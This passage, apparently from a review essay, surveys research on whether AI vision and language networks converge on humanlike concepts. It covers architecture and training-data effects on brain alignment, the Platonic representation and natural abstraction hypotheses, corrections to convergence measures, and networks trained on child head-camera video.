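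Mahner and colleagues then averaged the 50 scores for each network and compared networks that differed in one respect. To test architecture, they used 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet pictures: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers and three hybrids. The differences between architectures were not statistically significant (p = 0.33 after correcting for five such tests, about 0.07 before). Architecture accounted for an estimated 7 per cent of the variation between networks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 29 per cent. A large effect is unlikely, but these data can't rule out a modest one.

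The training task did matter in one group of networks, which had the same convolutional architecture and training pictures but each learned a different visual task. The kind of task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation (p < 0.001). Networks that learned to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those that learned flat image properties had the fewest. However, all of these networks scored low compared with the full collection, and two other comparisons of training tasks found no significant difference.

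These results are mixed evidence for the view that shared input is enough. Six networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 categories, had dimensions no more widely shared than six matched networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories. Seven transformers trained on different web collections of captioned pictures differed less from one another than seven networks drawn at random. Conwell and colleagues had found that training pictures matter most, but they measured how well networks match the brain, whereas Mahner and colleagues measured how well networks match each other. The two measures are related, since networks with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted IT activity in two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76). Different factors could still drive each measure, so the two papers' findings need not agree.

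Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Large collections of photographs all show roughly the same world, so swapping one for another might change little even if that world determines the dimensions entirely. These comparisons therefore can't confirm the idea, since none of them included a network trained on a different visual world. Chen and Bonner began to test this by training networks of the same architecture separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still shared some dimensions, which were again the most brain-like, but Chen and Bonner call the analysis preliminary.

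### What a convolutional layout does without training

The best evidence that architecture matters comes from untrained networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (2020), Truzzi and Cusack used two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to argue that architecture contributed more than learned weights to similarity with IT. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested the role of architecture much more broadly in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). Bonner also co-wrote both studies of shared dimensions, so he has helped produce evidence on each side.

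According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, researchers built untrained convolutional, transformer and fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers gave the networks random weights and widened the last layer by orders of magnitude. They then used regression to predict the activity of neurons in macaque V4 and IT, and of voxels in human visual areas.

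Convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks all improved somewhat as they grew, but the convolutional networks became much better than the other two, even with the same number of units. The best convolutional networks sometimes rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting monkey IT. They came close to it in the early visual areas of the human brain and reached about 70 per cent of its score in the higher ones. AlexNet dates from 2012, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best current models.

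A random filter can be useful because it responds to some patterns and not to others. For example, one might give a large output where a patch is bright on the left and dark on the right. The network slides the filter across the image, sets negative outputs to zero, and pools neighbouring outputs, so the result depends less on exactly where the pattern was. The next layer applies random filters to these results, so it responds to combinations of patterns over a larger area. With enough units, some weighted sum of them is likely to follow the response of a given neuron, and the regression finds that sum.

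The researchers disrupted this process in two ways. First, they removed the step that sets negative outputs to zero. Without that step, two layers can do no more than one, since W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, where x is the list of pixel values and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. Each extra unit then only adds another weighted sum of the pixels. As this would suggest, performance fell sharply and widening the network stopped helping. Second, they scrambled the positions of the pixels, so that each filter received scattered points instead of a neighbouring patch. Performance also fell, and widening the network helped less.

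These two controls make the finding much stronger than the earlier one about untrained language models, whose brain scores turned out to depend almost entirely on sentence position and word rate. The damaged networks had about as many weights as the intact ones, so the regression's flexibility alone can't explain the difference. The result depended on how the network handled neighbouring parts of an image.

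But a simple classifier trained to recognise kinds of scene from the best untrained network's activity did far worse than one trained on AlexNet's activity. A network can apparently resemble visual cortex fairly well and still lack usable concepts of a kitchen or a beach.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) reported convolutional networks with random weights that matched the brain better than trained classifiers did. An evolutionary search had tried many layouts and kept those that scored well on brain alignment. The comparison with ordinary classifiers is therefore uneven, because brain data shaped these networks even though no weights were trained.

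### Brain-like learning rules

A company might keep an ordinary layout and copy the way the brain learns. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, compared backpropagation with three alternatives that use the same small convolutional network:

- **Feedback alignment** sends errors back through fixed random weights. Backpropagation has to use the network's own forward weights for this, and neurons have no known way to do that.
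- **Predictive coding** has each layer predict the activity of the layer below, and changes the connections to reduce the error of that local prediction.
- **Spike-timing-dependent plasticity** strengthens a connection when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Biologists have documented this rule well in mammalian cortex.

Each network learned to sort pictures into ten categories from 8,000 examples. Leutenegger then used representational similarity analysis to compare each network with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 THINGS pictures. The table gives the correlations for V1, the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which helps recognise objects, and IT.

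| Learning rule | Pictures sorted correctly | V1 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10.0% | 0.076 | −0.005 | 0.008 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 63.2% | 0.064 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Predictive coding | 56.6% | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Backpropagation | 82.4% | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Feedback alignment | 39.0% | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.07–0.11 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.04–0.07 |

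The untrained network matched V1 best, and two of the brain-like learning rules did better than backpropagation. This shows that training is unnecessary for the match. Leutenegger concludes that architecture drives the match in early vision, but every network in the experiment had the same architecture, so the results don't show that another would do worse. The trained networks were also at a disadvantage because they learned from pictures 32 pixels wide and were then given pictures 224 pixels wide, a change that harms random filters less. Kazemian and his colleagues did compare different architectures.

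All the rules scored about the same in IT, but this is weak evidence that the learning rule doesn't affect concepts. The best score was only about a third of the lower edge of the noise ceiling, so the networks may all have matched IT equally badly. In the predictive-coding and spike-timing networks, the alternative rules changed only the earlier layers, and the layer that Leutenegger compared with IT still learned by backpropagation. The data from one of the three people contained almost no usable signal. The experiment's design is useful, but its scale was very small, and Leutenegger says that larger networks might behave differently.

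In *Rapid unsupervised alignment natural image manifold* (Passi, 2025), a brain-like learning rule that works locally and without labels strongly improved a convolutional network's predictions of activity in human visual cortex after relatively few images. The first half of the network could then stay fixed while the rest learned to classify images, with little loss in performance. This suggests that a simple rule may be enough for early and middle vision, but it doesn't show that the rule produces more humanlike concepts than backpropagation would.

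### More pictures and larger networks

The studies of trained and untrained networks cover the two ends of training. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, covered the range between them by training more than 600 networks from scratch. They varied the architecture, size and number of training images, which ranged from one per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of images of objects chosen to reflect what people encounter. They compared each network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and with the mistakes primates make when recognising objects.

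Architecture made a clear difference when the networks were trained on few pictures. Purely convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well before any training, while transformers needed far more data before their scores began to rise. CORnet-S, a recurrent network, in which activity loops back through the same units as it does in the brain, did better than both when data were scarce. Its lead shrank as the number of pictures grew, and the architectures ended up with similar scores.

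Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to the scores, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. If c is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the curves are:

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 c^(−0.06)

match with the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 c^(−0.16)

At c = 10⁴, these give 0.19 for behaviour and 0.35 for the brain. A hundred times more computation raises the scores to 0.39 and 0.42, and another hundredfold increase raises them to 0.54 and 0.45. The match with behaviour keeps rising, while the match with the brain levels off just below half the maximum score. The brain match levelled off in the same way when networks learned from unlabelled pictures.

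The behaviour curve approaches a perfect score, but extremely slowly. Reaching 0.9 would require a c of about 10¹⁹, ten trillion times the computation that gives 0.39. A small error in the exponent would change this figure enormously, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The behavioural test also covers only object recognition in 240 pictures.

Extra computation improved the match to the brain more when it was used to train on more pictures than when it was used for larger networks. The kind of picture also mattered. Networks trained only on places matched the brain less well than the curve for general collections predicted, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match. This fits Conwell and colleagues' finding that the choice of pictures affects the brain match, and it may explain why Mahner and colleagues, who compared two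 broad collections, saw no such effect on shared dimensions.

Data also mattered more than architecture for human judgements of simple shapes. One experiment in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) used 11 four-sided figures, from squares to irregular ones, and measured how dissimilar two figures were for people by how easily they could spot one among copies of the other. The networks' dissimilarities correlated with the human ones at up to almost 0.9, against a noise ceiling of 0.99. A model built from explicit properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached 0.68. Every network trained on two billion web pictures did much better than that model, while those trained on the usual ImageNet set did worse.

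Pajot and colleagues tested which properties of the networks predicted their scores by fitting a regression and shuffling one property at a time. Shuffling the size of the training set lowered the share of variance explained (R²) by 0.84, and shuffling architecture lowered it by 0.23. The transformers' small advantage disappeared when they were compared only with modern convolutional networks. The study used ready-made networks, so its comparison is less controlled than Gokce and Schrimpf's, and networks with larger training sets also tended to be larger. A web collection may also contain more diagrams than ImageNet does, in which case the kind of picture matters as well as the number. The networks still did worse than people on a harder test that required matching photographs with drawings made of simple shapes.

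### Do the results conflict?

Differences in the amount of training explain much of the apparent conflict over architecture. Kazemian and colleagues tested untrained networks, where convolution gives a large advantage. Conwell and colleagues mostly compared networks after extensive training, when other architectures have caught up. Gokce and Schrimpf observed both stages using the same measures. Convolution seems to give networks a head start that other architectures can overcome with enough training images.

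The results also concern different parts of the brain. Random convolutional networks do best in early visual areas and fall well behind even AlexNet in higher human areas. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* found that trained networks were much more accurate than the same network with random weights in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, followed a family of transformers through training and found that they matched early sensory areas first, and later areas only after considerably more training.

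Concepts depend more on those later areas, so the success of untrained networks is weaker evidence about concepts than the headline suggests. Chen and Bonner checked this directly by comparing the 100 most widely shared dimensions in a late layer with the meanings of captions people had written for the pictures. The correlation was 0.37 for trained networks and 0.05 for untrained ones, whose shared dimensions mostly captured features such as broad changes in brightness.

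The choice of measure is a harder problem to solve. Conwell and colleagues found that many networks with clearly different representations predicted the brain about equally well, and they suspect that the standard methods are too flexible to tell these networks apart. If so, the methods may be missing some real effects of architecture. The method also affects how high networks can score. Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, replaced the usual fixed regression with one that selects different parts of the image for different brain areas, and predicted brain activity significantly better from the same networks. Some of the shortfall that Gokce and Schrimpf found may therefore come from their regression rather than from the networks.

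Yet networks also fall short on less flexible measures. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans using representational similarity analysis, which doesn't reweight a network's units. For real objects, the networks fully captured the early stages of processing but not the later ones. For artificial objects, they fully captured neither. Architecture, training and recurrence made no difference. In such cases, networks score equally because they fail in the same way, so equal scores are weak evidence that all architectures arrive at human concepts.

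For a robot with a copied cortex, the evidence so far suggests that a convolutional layout would help most if the robot had few pictures to learn from. If it had a large and varied collection, the layout would probably make little difference to how it groups ordinary objects. None of these experiments tested concepts such as secrets or promises, and none of the networks copied the cortex in much detail. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) came closer to doing so by adding circuits modelled on V1 to convolutional networks, including one in which activity around a cell's patch suppresses its response. But it aimed to explain V1, which is at the opposite end of the stream from the areas that matter most for concepts. Gokce and Schrimpf think that brain scores may have levelled off because all the architectures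 they tried lack something the brain has. Copying the later areas more closely would be one way to test this.

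## Whether learning from the same data is enough

Vision networks with different architectures match the brain about equally well once they are trained on enough images. People who think learning from the same data is enough expect the same result far beyond vision. Several theories with different assumptions explain why this might happen.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and the events that produce them are like the objects.

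Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ear shape, fur or the usual background. Most of these shortcuts stop working if it also has to describe the animals, predict how they will move and judge how far away they are. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best solution because they can express more solutions, while two small networks may find different approximations of it. Size could instead make networks differ more, since a large network can also express needlessly complicated solutions. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

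They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. The learner in the proof sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It does this best when the similarity between its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If plates and forks each appear 10 per cent of the time and appear together 4 per cent of the time, their PMI is log(0.04/0.01) ≈ 1.4. If they appeared together only 1 per cent of the time, their PMI would be 0.

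One learner could see pictures of events while another reads descriptions of them. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, the picture of a plate and the picture of a fork occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. The PMIs are therefore the same for both learners, so they end up with the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues accept that the proof holds only when observations lose no information. Real pictures and descriptions don't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and people choose what to write about, so they mention a black sheep more readily than a white one. Huh and colleagues suggest that when information is lost, two learners will agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In the favourable case of colour, they derived similarities between colours from how often the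 colours occur together in photographs, and compared these with the similarities in language models. Both sets roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from larger comparisons. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more kinds of visual task also had more similar representations. They also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network treated as most similar. They then found the ten other captions that the language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average fraction of the ten pictures whose captions were among the ten captions. It rose steadily as language models got better at predicting text, but reached only 0.16 out of 1, so even the best pairs of models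 averaged fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

### Natural abstractions

In his natural abstraction hypothesis, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth also attributes convergence to the structure of the world. The steam in a pressure cooker contains a huge number of molecules, but it affects almost everything outside the pot only through a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world works like this, that very different learners will find the same summaries, and that these are largely the concepts people already use.

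This assumes that a learner needs to predict things at some distance from their causes, and that only a few summaries are useful for doing so. The hypothesis predicts that even an AI with a design very unlike a human's will have something close to the concept of a tree. Its predictions about embarrassment or promises are less clear, because these concepts are useful summaries mainly for a learner that has to predict people.

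*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a review on the forum LessWrong, explains that brain-like representations matter for AI safety because an AI's concepts should be easier to identify if they resemble human ones. Another post on the forum describes the visual dimensions that Chen and Bonner found in many networks as among the strongest evidence yet for natural abstractions. These dimensions are good evidence that different networks converge, but all those networks learned from photographs taken by people. A learner with other senses or interests would be a harder test of natural abstractions.

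### Contravariance theory

Hard problems have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two networks that solve the same hard problem should resemble each other. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins proposed this idea informally, and *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) later turned it into theorems.

Two networks' layers are weakly aligned if weighted sums of the units in one, plus a constant, reproduce the units in the other. They are strongly aligned if each unit matches a single unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale. On a hard task, weak alignment can force strong alignment, even though it looks much easier to achieve. Many networks use units that stay at zero until their total input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The threshold puts a kink in the unit's response, and a weighted sum cannot move or erase a kink. If two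 networks are weakly aligned both before and after the threshold is applied, their kinks must therefore fall in the same places.

How much this guarantees depends on the task:

share of units with an exact counterpart ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units whose kinks a network of that design must use to solve the task. If a layer has 200 units and the task requires 140 of them, at least 70 per cent have a counterpart. If an easy task requires only 10, the guarantee covers 5 per cent.

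Another theorem covers two networks that are known to agree only at a late layer, near the output. If neither has redundant units, they must also agree at the layer before it, and so on back towards the input, except in rare cases. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The proof also works for networks of different widths and depths, provided that their layers can be matched up. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when both solve sufficiently hard tasks without redundant units.

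Nobody has shown that brains or large networks are minimal in this sense. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. They also assume that training isn't biased towards the rare exceptions, and they leave both assumptions as questions for future work. In support, they cite a finding that recurrent networks trained from different random starts behaved more alike on harder tasks, even though their weights differed more.

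The theory supports only part of the claim that shared input is enough. It makes layout less important, but it compares two solutions to the same task, and the builder chooses the task. Predicting the next word and living a human life are different tasks in the same world. The Platonic hypothesis covers solutions to different tasks, and Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between those. Byrnes could therefore accept every theorem and still hold that a machine with a different reward function may want different things.

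The theorems also suggest that researchers should worry less about which similarity measure to use, since on hard tasks networks that match on the loosest measure also match on the strictest. This is difficult to reconcile with Qian and colleagues' results, in which more accurate networks looked more like monkeys under one measure and less like them under another. The theorems do explain some disagreements between measures. For example, if two networks have the same kinds of unit but different numbers of copies of each, they will look alike under regression but may not under representational similarity analysis.

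### Where networks agree, they match the brain better

If networks and brains converge for the same reason, networks should match the brain on the same items on which they agree with one another. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*. They developed a method for choosing stimuli by how similarly several high-performing networks represent them, whereas most studies fix the stimuli and compare many networks. They used it to pick sets of sentences on which language models agreed strongly or weakly, and sets of images on which vision networks did.

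In both language and vision, the networks matched the brain better on the high-agreement set than on the low-agreement set. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks, because the experimenters varied the level of agreement and predicted the result. But the two sets also differ in whatever makes networks agree on them. If that is a simple feature that both networks and brains respond to, the result could reflect that feature rather than shared concepts. Hosseini and colleagues did examine which features distinguish the two sets.

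The finding supports the universal representation hypothesis, which holds that features shared across networks are also shared with people, and that features found in only one network have no human counterpart. Hosseini and Bonner were among its defenders in CCN's public debate *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025). The organisers pointed out that if the hypothesis is true, comparing networks to find the most brain-like one is futile. Critics argued that unshared features may still reflect a network's architecture, objective or learning rule, and may sometimes match the brain.

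The Platonic hypothesis also suggests that larger and more capable language models should match the brain better. The evidence for this is mixed, although *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that they support it. When one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another prediction is that models trained on more kinds of task should match better. In one study, training models to follow many different instructions improved the match by 6 per cent on average, but another study that controlled for size found no significant benefit. Most of the studies also used encoding models, and simple features can inflate their scores.

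### Two language models with different main languages

Developers have trained similar language models, each mainly on a different language, which allows a larger change of input than the vision comparisons did. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, which share an architecture and have about 7 billion weights each. LLaMA-2's training text was about 90 per cent English, and Baichuan2's was roughly 55 per cent Chinese.

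The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in a scanner for about 100 minutes: 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. Guo and colleagues fitted an encoding model for each language and tested it on whole held-out sections of the recording, which avoids the shuffling error that inflated earlier brain scores. The table gives the correlations divided by the noise ceiling, and includes XLM-R, a much smaller model trained on many languages.

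| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 share an architecture but differ in their main training language, and that difference had a large effect on how well they matched listeners. LLaMA-2 matched English listeners much better than Baichuan2 did, while Baichuan2 was much better at matching Chinese listeners.

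This is only one matched pair, and the two companies' training texts also differed in quality and subject matter. Scientists recorded each of the study's three languages at a different site, so it is risky to compare one model's English score with its Chinese score. The site differences are less of a problem for the reversal, because both models were tested on the same recordings at each site, and a noisy scanner should lower both scores.

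The result shows that input matters, but it doesn't show that input is enough, since both models had the same architecture. XLM-R provides suggestive evidence that it might be. It has a different design and uses the words on both sides of each word, yet it scored about as well in every language as the two larger models did in their best language. But it also differs from them in size and training text, so the comparison isn't controlled.

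The two models could have the same concepts despite the reversal. A model that has read little Chinese may fail to extract the meaning of a Chinese sentence, as someone who speaks only English would. The pattern across brain regions fits this explanation. For the mainly English models, scores fell as the listener's language became grammatically more distant from English, and they fell 2.3 times as steeply in a frontal region associated with grammar as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. Each slope is based on only three languages, and the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.8.

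### What twins suggest about brain layout

People's brains differ in layout too, and comparing twins helps show where the differences come from. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are much more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes probably explain much of the variation in it. The share that genes explain is called heritability, and the simplest estimate of it is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.4, the estimate is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

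Petre, Lindquist and Wager, in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, used scans to measure the layout and the representations of each brain region. Layout means where on the cortex different kinds of activity occur. They described representations with the kind of dissimilarity table used in representational similarity analysis. Among 414 people, representations in the higher areas of the cortex were similar from person to person even where layouts differed considerably. Among 394 twins, representations were less heritable than layouts and were sensitive to the environment the twins grew up in.

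This fits the view that experience shapes concepts more than wiring does. But the twins all had human bodies, drives and brains. Their brains had the same cell types and much the same long-range connections, so they differed far less in design than a brain and a transformer do. In sensory and motor areas, where biology constrains the wiring more tightly, people with different layouts did have different representations. The comparison of heritabilities also depends on how reliable the two measurements are, because noise makes any trait look less heritable.

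### How much agreement survives correction

Some of the apparent convergence between vision and language comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. Larger networks often represent each item with more numbers, and when there are more numbers per item than there are items, some measures show similarity even between unrelated data. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, and the more pairs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will match well by chance.

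Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by pairing pictures with the wrong captions many times and finding the best-layer score each time. They took the score that only 5 per cent of these shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.10/0.80 ≈ 0.13.

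Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when the match was measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares whole tables of similarities. It stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on how far apart they are.

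Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, correcting the best-layer score reversed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after correction. They therefore consider convergence of whole tables an open question.

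The nearest-neighbour result is weaker in larger collections of pictures and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more items. A vision network and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so both models match it with those. In a large one, the vision network can match it with cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with others about the same make of car.

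An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the larger collection tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to this, and both papers report that agreement stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. But in Koepke and colleagues' test, agreement between models trained on the same kind of data didn't collapse in the same way. Models can therefore agree on fine distinctions, but a vision network and a language model apparently don't. Using stronger language models or more detailed captions didn't close the gap, although Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised the overall score.

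*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers evidence of agreement on a larger scale by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

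So far, the evidence suggests that vision networks and language models converge on broad categories. Both group cars with cars and dogs with dogs, but their finer distinctions depend on the data each learned from. Convergence is therefore a better reason to trust a machine's concept of "vehicle" than its distinction between teasing and humiliating somebody.

### Shared sources and missing information

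Even real agreement between models may come from how they were trained and designed rather than from the world itself. Many vision networks learn from the same few picture collections, and many language models learn from overlapping copies of the web. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and tend to choose designs that run well on the available hardware. Either habit could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

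People also took the photographs and wrote the text. A photograph usually shows something that a person thought worth showing, and a sentence divides the world into human categories. A vision network and a language model may therefore represent things similarly partly because people produced the training data for both. This hardly matters to a company that trains its robot on human data anyway, but it is a serious problem for the more general claim that any capable learner will end up with human concepts, because almost all the evidence comes from learners trained on human data.

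Philosophers have questioned what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but objects that they cannot converge to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, because it is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a unit becomes active for horses and for cows on a dark night, its activity alone doesn't settle whether it represents horses and sometimes errs, or represents "horse or cow in the dark". Correlations between networks can't settle this either, since two networks may respond to cows in the dark in the same way. Testing how a network uses the unit in a task would be more informative.

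A model also cannot learn what its data leaves out, even if people learn from the same data. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and whether words can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Text may also leave out much of what people know through their bodies. If a household robot learned only from silent video, it would see an old woman fall, get up and speak to it, but it would not hear her ask it to keep the fall secret. A larger network or a more brain-like layout could not recover her words, because the video doesn't contain them.

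## Training on what a child sees and hears

Most of the networks described so far learned from photographs and web text that adults chose to produce, in far larger amounts than anyone could look at or read. If shared input makes concepts humanlike, the best input to try might be what children see and hear. Training data can resemble a child's experience in content, amount or order, and matching one doesn't guarantee matching the others. For example, a hundred million words of film subtitles is similar in amount to the language a child hears, but different in content from what toddlers hear.

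### Video from a child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on what one child saw and heard between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The child wore a head camera, and 61 hours of recordings yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances. Those hours are only about 1 per cent of the child's waking time, and they leave out other parts of the child's experience, such as action.

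One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they didn't. For each frame, it reduces this penalty:

penalty = −log [e^(s/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the frame and its own utterance, the sum covers all the utterances the network is currently comparing, and τ is a constant such as 0.07. Suppose a frame of a ball has a similarity of 0.5 to its own utterance, "throw the ball", and 0.4 to "time for lunch". The penalty is about 0.21. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.2, the penalty falls to about 0.01. Over many frames, the word "ball" ends up close to pictures of balls without anyone labelling them.

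In the test, the network received a word and four frames from the same child's recordings, and had to pick the matching frame. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time on 22 common categories, where guessing would score 25 per cent. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, scored 66.7 per cent. When Vong and colleagues paired the utterances with random frames before training, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent, so the network must have learned the words from which utterances and frames occurred together.

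The model did much worse on images from outside the child's home. It scored 34.7 per cent on pictures of single objects against a white background, while CLIP, which had been trained on many such pictures, scored 99.4 per cent.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children. On 41 categories, the best networks for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score was for the child whose parents often discussed things that weren't in view. Giving the original child's network about 3.5 times as much data raised its score on the 22 categories only slightly, to 63.2 per cent. Using a transformer for the language part made little difference, so the recordings seem to have mattered more than the architecture.

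### When speech doesn't match the view

BabyView, a newer collection, contains more than 860 hours of head-camera video from over 30 children. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used it to train two kinds of network, one that learns to match pictures with words, as CLIP does, and one that learns to write captions. They also trained both kinds on three other collections, using roughly similar numbers of pictures and utterances. The test, on which guessing would score 50 per cent, covered nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence, using words from each network's own training vocabulary.

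| Training data | Match between words and pictures (0 to 1) | Matching network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

A ready-made CLIP network scored 78.8 per cent. The second column shows how much the real pairs of words and pictures differ from randomly shuffled pairs, as measured with a web-trained network. By this measure, what people said near the infants was almost unrelated to what the camera was recording at that moment.

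To isolate the effect of this mismatch, Lin and colleagues kept the captioned photographs but shuffled a growing share of the captions. The matching network's accuracy fell from 66.5 per cent to 64.6 per cent with half the captions shuffled, 61.2 per cent with three-quarters shuffled and 48.8 per cent with all of them shuffled. Poor matching therefore harmed learning, but surprisingly little until more than three-quarters of the captions were shuffled. The four collections also differ in other ways, such as utterance length.

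Vong and colleagues used different tests, so their much higher scores are not directly comparable with these. Their network scored best on common objects in familiar rooms. On objects against a white background, its score was only (34.7 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 13 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. For the best BabyView network in the table, the figure was (53.6 − 50) / (100 − 50) ≈ 7 per cent.

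Lin and colleagues also used an older test that measures how similar a network's answers are to people's. Networks that did well on the new test tended to give more humanlike answers on the older one. By that standard, the networks trained on the infants' recordings had less humanlike concepts than those trained on captioned photographs.

Infants do learn words from such input, so they must use something these networks lack. Lin and colleagues suggest this could include following someone's gaze, connecting speech with earlier or later events, and acting on objects.

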